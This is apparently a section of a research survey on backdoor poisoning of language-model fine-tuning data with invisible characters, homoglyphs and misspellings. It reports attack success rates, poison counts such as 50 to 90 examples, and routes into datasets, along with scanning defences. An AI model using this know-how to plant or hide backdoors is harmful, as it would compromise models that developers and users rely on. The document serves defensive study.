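In most respects, curated fine-tuning datasets are easier to poison with character-level changes than web text is. They usually don't go through the steps that delete or convert characters in web text. In experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor. However, an attacker needs a way to get records into the dataset, and the builder can scan all of it for unusual code points within minutes. Such a scan finds invisible characters and most homoglyphs but misses misspellings.

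### How developers prepare fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples to turn it into a chatbot or prepare it for a particular task. Each example is usually a structured record with a prompt and a response. Developers get these records from public datasets, hired writers, users' conversations and other language models.

*Olmo 3* describes how its developers made programming examples. They collected prompts from several existing datasets, had the model QwQ-32B write up to 16 responses to each, and kept the responses that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. They also removed training examples that overlapped with the questions used to evaluate the finished model, a step called decontamination. They counted an example as overlapping if it contained at least half of an evaluation question's eight-word sequences.

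The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models meant to run on users' devices, describes two fine-tuning datasets drawn from 67 and 79 sources. The developers filtered some open-source datasets heavily but their curated proprietary ones only lightly. Semantic deduplication removed the most data, and decontamination was the last step.

These steps check for wrong answers, repeated content and leaked test questions, so a single altered character would rarely affect the outcome. Two of them could still disrupt a poison. If a developer keeps only the prompts and generates new responses, an altered "review" in the prompt can survive, but the attacker's response does not. The fine-tuned model then learns nothing harmful from the record, unless the prompt leads the generating model to write the payload itself. Semantic deduplication could remove many short records that share a long payload,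 because the payload makes up much of each record, but it is less likely to match records on different subjects.

Most records in curated fine-tuning datasets were never web pages, so they need no HTML extraction and don't go through Trafilatura's character test. Records built from scraped pages or PDFs are an exception. A dataset in one known language may also need no language filter.

It is unclear what these open recipes do to individual characters, or whether common training libraries change any when they load the records. Comparing the text before and after each step, as with an extractor, would settle this. If neither the recipe nor the library removes an invisible character, the tokenizer probably won't either.

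### Early attacks on smaller models

Researchers have shown that character-level triggers could work in fine-tuning data. In 2020, *BadNL* used 24 zero-width characters and 31 control codes as triggers. The researchers hid them in a word of a product or movie review and changed the review's label to the sentiment they wanted the model to predict. A year later, *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* replaced the first few letters of a text with homoglyphs. It also tested fluent sentences written by a language model as triggers.

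| Task | Trigger | Poisoned share of the data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating movie reviews (*BadNL*) | invisible characters | 3% | at least 90% |
| English–German translation (*BadNL*) | invisible characters | above 0.6%, or 27,000 sentence pairs | above 90% |
| Detecting toxic comments (*Hidden Backdoors*) | three homoglyphs | 3% | 98.65% |
| Detecting toxic comments (*Hidden Backdoors*) | three homoglyphs | 0.3%, or 87 comments | 97.91% |
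| English–French translation (*Hidden Backdoors*) | three homoglyphs | 0.05%, or 20,000 sentence pairs | nearly 100% |
| English–French translation (*Hidden Backdoors*) | generated sentences | just under 0.5%, or 200,000 sentence pairs | 95.1% |
| Answering questions (*Hidden Backdoors*) | three homoglyphs | 0.03%, or 27 questions | over 90% |

The abstract of the homoglyph paper reports a success rate of at least 97% for toxic comments, which covers both homoglyph and generated-sentence triggers, and 95.1% for translation, which matches the result for generated sentences. The question-answering attack, which reached 91.12% with 27 poisoned examples, used homoglyphs. It also required the researchers to insert the false answer into the passage that the model searched.

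*BadNL*'s headline results, with success rates of 99.3% to 100%, used far more poison than the table suggests. The training data included a poisoned copy of every original sentence, so half of it was poisoned. With 10% poison and a single invisible character, success on longer movie reviews ranged from 71.8% when the character was in the middle of the text to 100% when it was at the end.

Neither team put its poison through a web-cleaning pipeline. *BadNL* applied standard preprocessing to the inputs of its older-style models, including text normalization, word filtering and tokenization. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* preprocessed its toxic-comment data only by merging six toxicity labels into one and balancing the number of toxic and harmless comments, which doesn't change any characters in the text.

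Both attacks also relied on fixed vocabularies, and the models learned to associate the "unknown" token with the attacker's label. Most current tokenizers don't need that token, so these success rates may not apply to current models.

*BadNL* reports complete success with zero-width triggers against a BERT model, which is hard to explain because BERT's published text cleaner deletes format characters. The experiment probably used a version without that cleaner.

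The homoglyph trigger had weaknesses. A translation model that learned the trigger at the start of sentences responded to it 99.8% of the time there, but only 5.7% of the time at the end. In one of the paper's examples, all three look-alikes are styled mathematical letters, which NFKC would convert to plain letters. The researchers concede that a simple spelling check would filter out homoglyphs, and they designed the generated sentences to avoid that check.

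### Can larger models learn invisible sequences?

More recently, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models that generate free text, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles. They put an invisible mark in some of the documents. They used adapter training, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

Each mark has a 20-character cue, which goes into the prompt, and a 12-character reply, which the model must reproduce exactly. A model choosing at random from the marks' 121 characters would get all 12 right about once in 10²⁵ attempts. The table shows how often the models succeeded.

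| Text | Mistral, 40 marked documents | LLaMA-2, 40 marked documents | Mistral, 50 marked documents | LLaMA-2, 50 marked documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 28.0% | 69.0% | 43.1% | 73.1% |
| Poems | 87.5% | 75.3% | 90.3% | 81.5% |
| News | 29.8% | 81.5% | 77.2% | 89.8% |

The rate was close to zero with only a few marked documents, then rose steeply as more were added. On news articles, ten more marked documents raised Mistral's rate from 29.8% to 77.2%. The number of marked documents mattered much more than their share of the data. When Li and colleagues kept the number fixed and added unmarked text until marked documents made up as little as 0.25% of the data, the rates fluctuated without falling steadily.

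They then tested whether the marks could prove that a model had trained on a document. They compared each mark with 99 others that they had never used. Across both models and all three kinds of text, they tested 30 marks and detected 29, or 96.7%. Mistral never reproduced the remaining mark, which was in the news articles. In more than 100,000 prompts, no model produced the reply from an unused mark, so there were no false positives. These tests used 40 marked documents, except for Mistral on blogs, which needed 60.

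Fine-tuned models can therefore learn invisible sequences and reproduce them exactly. But these are provenance marks, and several features of the experiment made the task easier than an attack:

- Each document repeated its mark many times, about 10 to 13 times in a poem or blog post and 46 times in a news article. Forty marked documents thus contained at least 400 copies, and the models went through the data three times.
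- The prompts came from the marked documents themselves. An attacker's trigger would have to work in text that the model had never seen.
- Isolated invisible characters gave weak results in early tests, so the researchers grouped them in fours. A single zero-width space in "review" may be harder to learn.

On the other hand, a backdoor may be easier for a model to learn, because the model only has to notice the trigger and respond with ordinary text, rather than write 12 rare characters in the right order. Li and colleagues do not claim that their marks work in every kind of full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters. But they saw the same general pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, a larger and newer model, using 100 documents per mark.

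### How many poisoned examples does fine-tuning need?

Souly and colleagues tested this with visible triggers. Through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German whenever a trigger followed an English question. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 0.09% of the largest dataset.

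A curve fitted to the results suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Adding clean data therefore offers almost no protection. The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, mattered more. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, answered 96% of harmful questions with the trigger and refused all of them without it. With a similar-looking trigger, it refused 93% of the time. Character-level poisons need this precision because the model has to distinguish an altered "review" from the ordinary word. No one has repeated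 the experiment with invisible characters or homoglyphs, so the figure of 50 to 90 examples is only a rough guide for them.

Later training can undo the attack. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Examples that directly contradict the payload worked much faster, as they did against the pretraining backdoor. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers brought the attack's success rate below 30%.

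### How would an attacker get records into the dataset?

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) calls fine-tuning an "arguably more accessible" target than pretraining, which is plausible for datasets that accept outside contributions. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), which compares open fine-tuning datasets, reports that Tülu 3's builders started with 23.3 million candidate prompts from more than 20 sources and kept 939,344 examples. The sources included WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote.

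The builders kept about 4% of the candidates, but not at random. They could keep or reject a whole source at once, so an attacker's chances would depend mostly on choosing a source they would keep. If the selection had been random, the attacker would have had to submit about 2,200 records to get 90 into the final dataset, which is about a third of the 6,300 comments in the simplest estimate for a web crawl.

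A volunteer or contractor who writes both sides of a conversation can directly pair a trigger with a payload, which is harder for a ChatGPT user, who writes only the prompts. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that the feasibility of this is less studied than that of poisoning the web. A company's private records are even harder to reach, although customers write part of any customer-service transcript.

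### What human reviewers can and cannot see

People can read every record in a small dataset, but they won't see an invisible trigger. *BadNL* asked ten online workers to compare the meaning of clean and altered texts, using 100 pairs for each of seven kinds of trigger. The workers rated the pairs with invisible characters as the closest in meaning, as expected, since the two texts looked identical on a web page. They weren't told to look for poison, but telling them wouldn't have made the characters visible.

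A reviewer has a better chance of noticing the payload. A German answer to an English question looks like a mistake, and so does a harmful answer in a dataset meant to teach refusals. The reviewer may delete the record without discovering why it was there. But a payload that recommends one company over another, or contains code with a subtle error, could easily pass as an ordinary answer.

Homoglyphs are also hard to see in most fonts. A reviewer can see a misspelling like "reveiw" but has little reason to suspect it among users' ordinary typos.

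### Scanning the whole dataset

A short program can detect what reviewers miss by counting how often each code point occurs and listing the records that contain rare ones. If Tülu 3's examples average 2,000 characters, the whole dataset has about 1.9 billion characters, which an ordinary computer can count in minutes. A reviewer then checks the list of code points and opens only the records that look suspicious.

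For an English dataset, the program should flag format characters, other default-ignorable characters and words that mix alphabets. It would find the first two versions of "review". It would also flag legitimate uses, but a person can check these or write rules to exclude them. Deleting the invisible characters and converting the look-alikes would then remove both triggers.

The program can also scan a web crawl, though one the size of FineWeb has roughly 30,000 times as much text as Tülu 3. Reviewing the results is the larger problem. If the scan flagged one document in a thousand, the builder would have to check about 940 records in Tülu 3 but more than 20 million pages in the crawl. The practical choice for a crawl is to delete or convert the characters automatically and accept some damage to legitimate text.

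Misspellings need a different check. The builder could list every rare word in the prompts and compare the responses to the prompts containing each one. Accidental typos should come with varied responses, so it would be suspicious if "reveiw" appeared in 60 records and all 60 recommended the same product. This check is easier in a small dataset, but it would fail if each poisoned record used a different misspelling or worded the payload differently.

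### Do language models notice the characters?

Developers already use language models to judge the quality of fine-tuning data, so these models might also detect altered text. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (Hellmeier, 2025) tested six models on ten methods of hiding a short message, or watermark, in text. Some methods add zero-width characters, while others use look-alike letters or unusual spaces. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether a text contained a watermark.

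| Model | Result on ten marked texts and one unmarked text |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | all correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | all correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | missed one marked text |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | much less accurate |
| Teuken 7B | detected one marked text and recognized the unmarked one |

Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected a method that replaces ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 4, missed it. All six detected StegCloak, which puts zero-width characters inside the text.

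The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how such a check would perform on real data. Hellmeier used a single passage of placeholder Latin and ran each test once. Only one text was unmarked, so the study cannot estimate the false-alarm rate, and even a 1% rate would flag more than 9,000 clean records in Tülu 3. Hellmeier's question also told the models what to look for, while a model that rates a record for helpfulness gets no such hint. One zero-width space is also a much weaker signal than a whole hidden message. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

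A simple program detects unusual code points without error, and even a perfect language model would be a slower and more expensive way to find them. A language model would be more useful afterwards, for judging whether a flagged joiner belongs to a Persian word or has no reason to be there. Reading the hidden message is harder, but a builder can remove the characters without knowing what they encode. None of the six models recovered the full message when told only the name of the method, and GPT-5 recovered it exactly from only five of the ten texts even when given the program that had created the marks.

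### Crawled and curated data compared

| | Web crawl | Curated fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning steps in the way | text extraction, language and quality filters, deduplication, sometimes rewriting | review, deduplication and decontamination, sometimes new responses |
| Attacker's access | anyone who can publish on a page that the crawler visits | contributors, contractors, and users whose conversations the developer collects |
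| Poisoned examples needed | 250 documents that survive cleaning, so far more on the web | 50 to 90 in the main test, 20 at a high learning rate |
| Reach | every model trained on the crawl | models trained on that dataset, often from one company |
| Cost of a full check | a program can scan everything, but with too many results for people to review | minutes to scan, with few enough results to review |

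The numbers in the third row come from tests with visible triggers and different payloads, so they show only a rough difference in scale.

Popular public datasets narrow the difference in reach because developers copy them into new collections. Tülu 3, for example, includes data from WildChat and OpenAssistant. One poisoned record could then enter the training data of several companies, each of which may assume that someone else has checked the source. A developer can scan the final combined dataset just before training instead of relying on that assumption.
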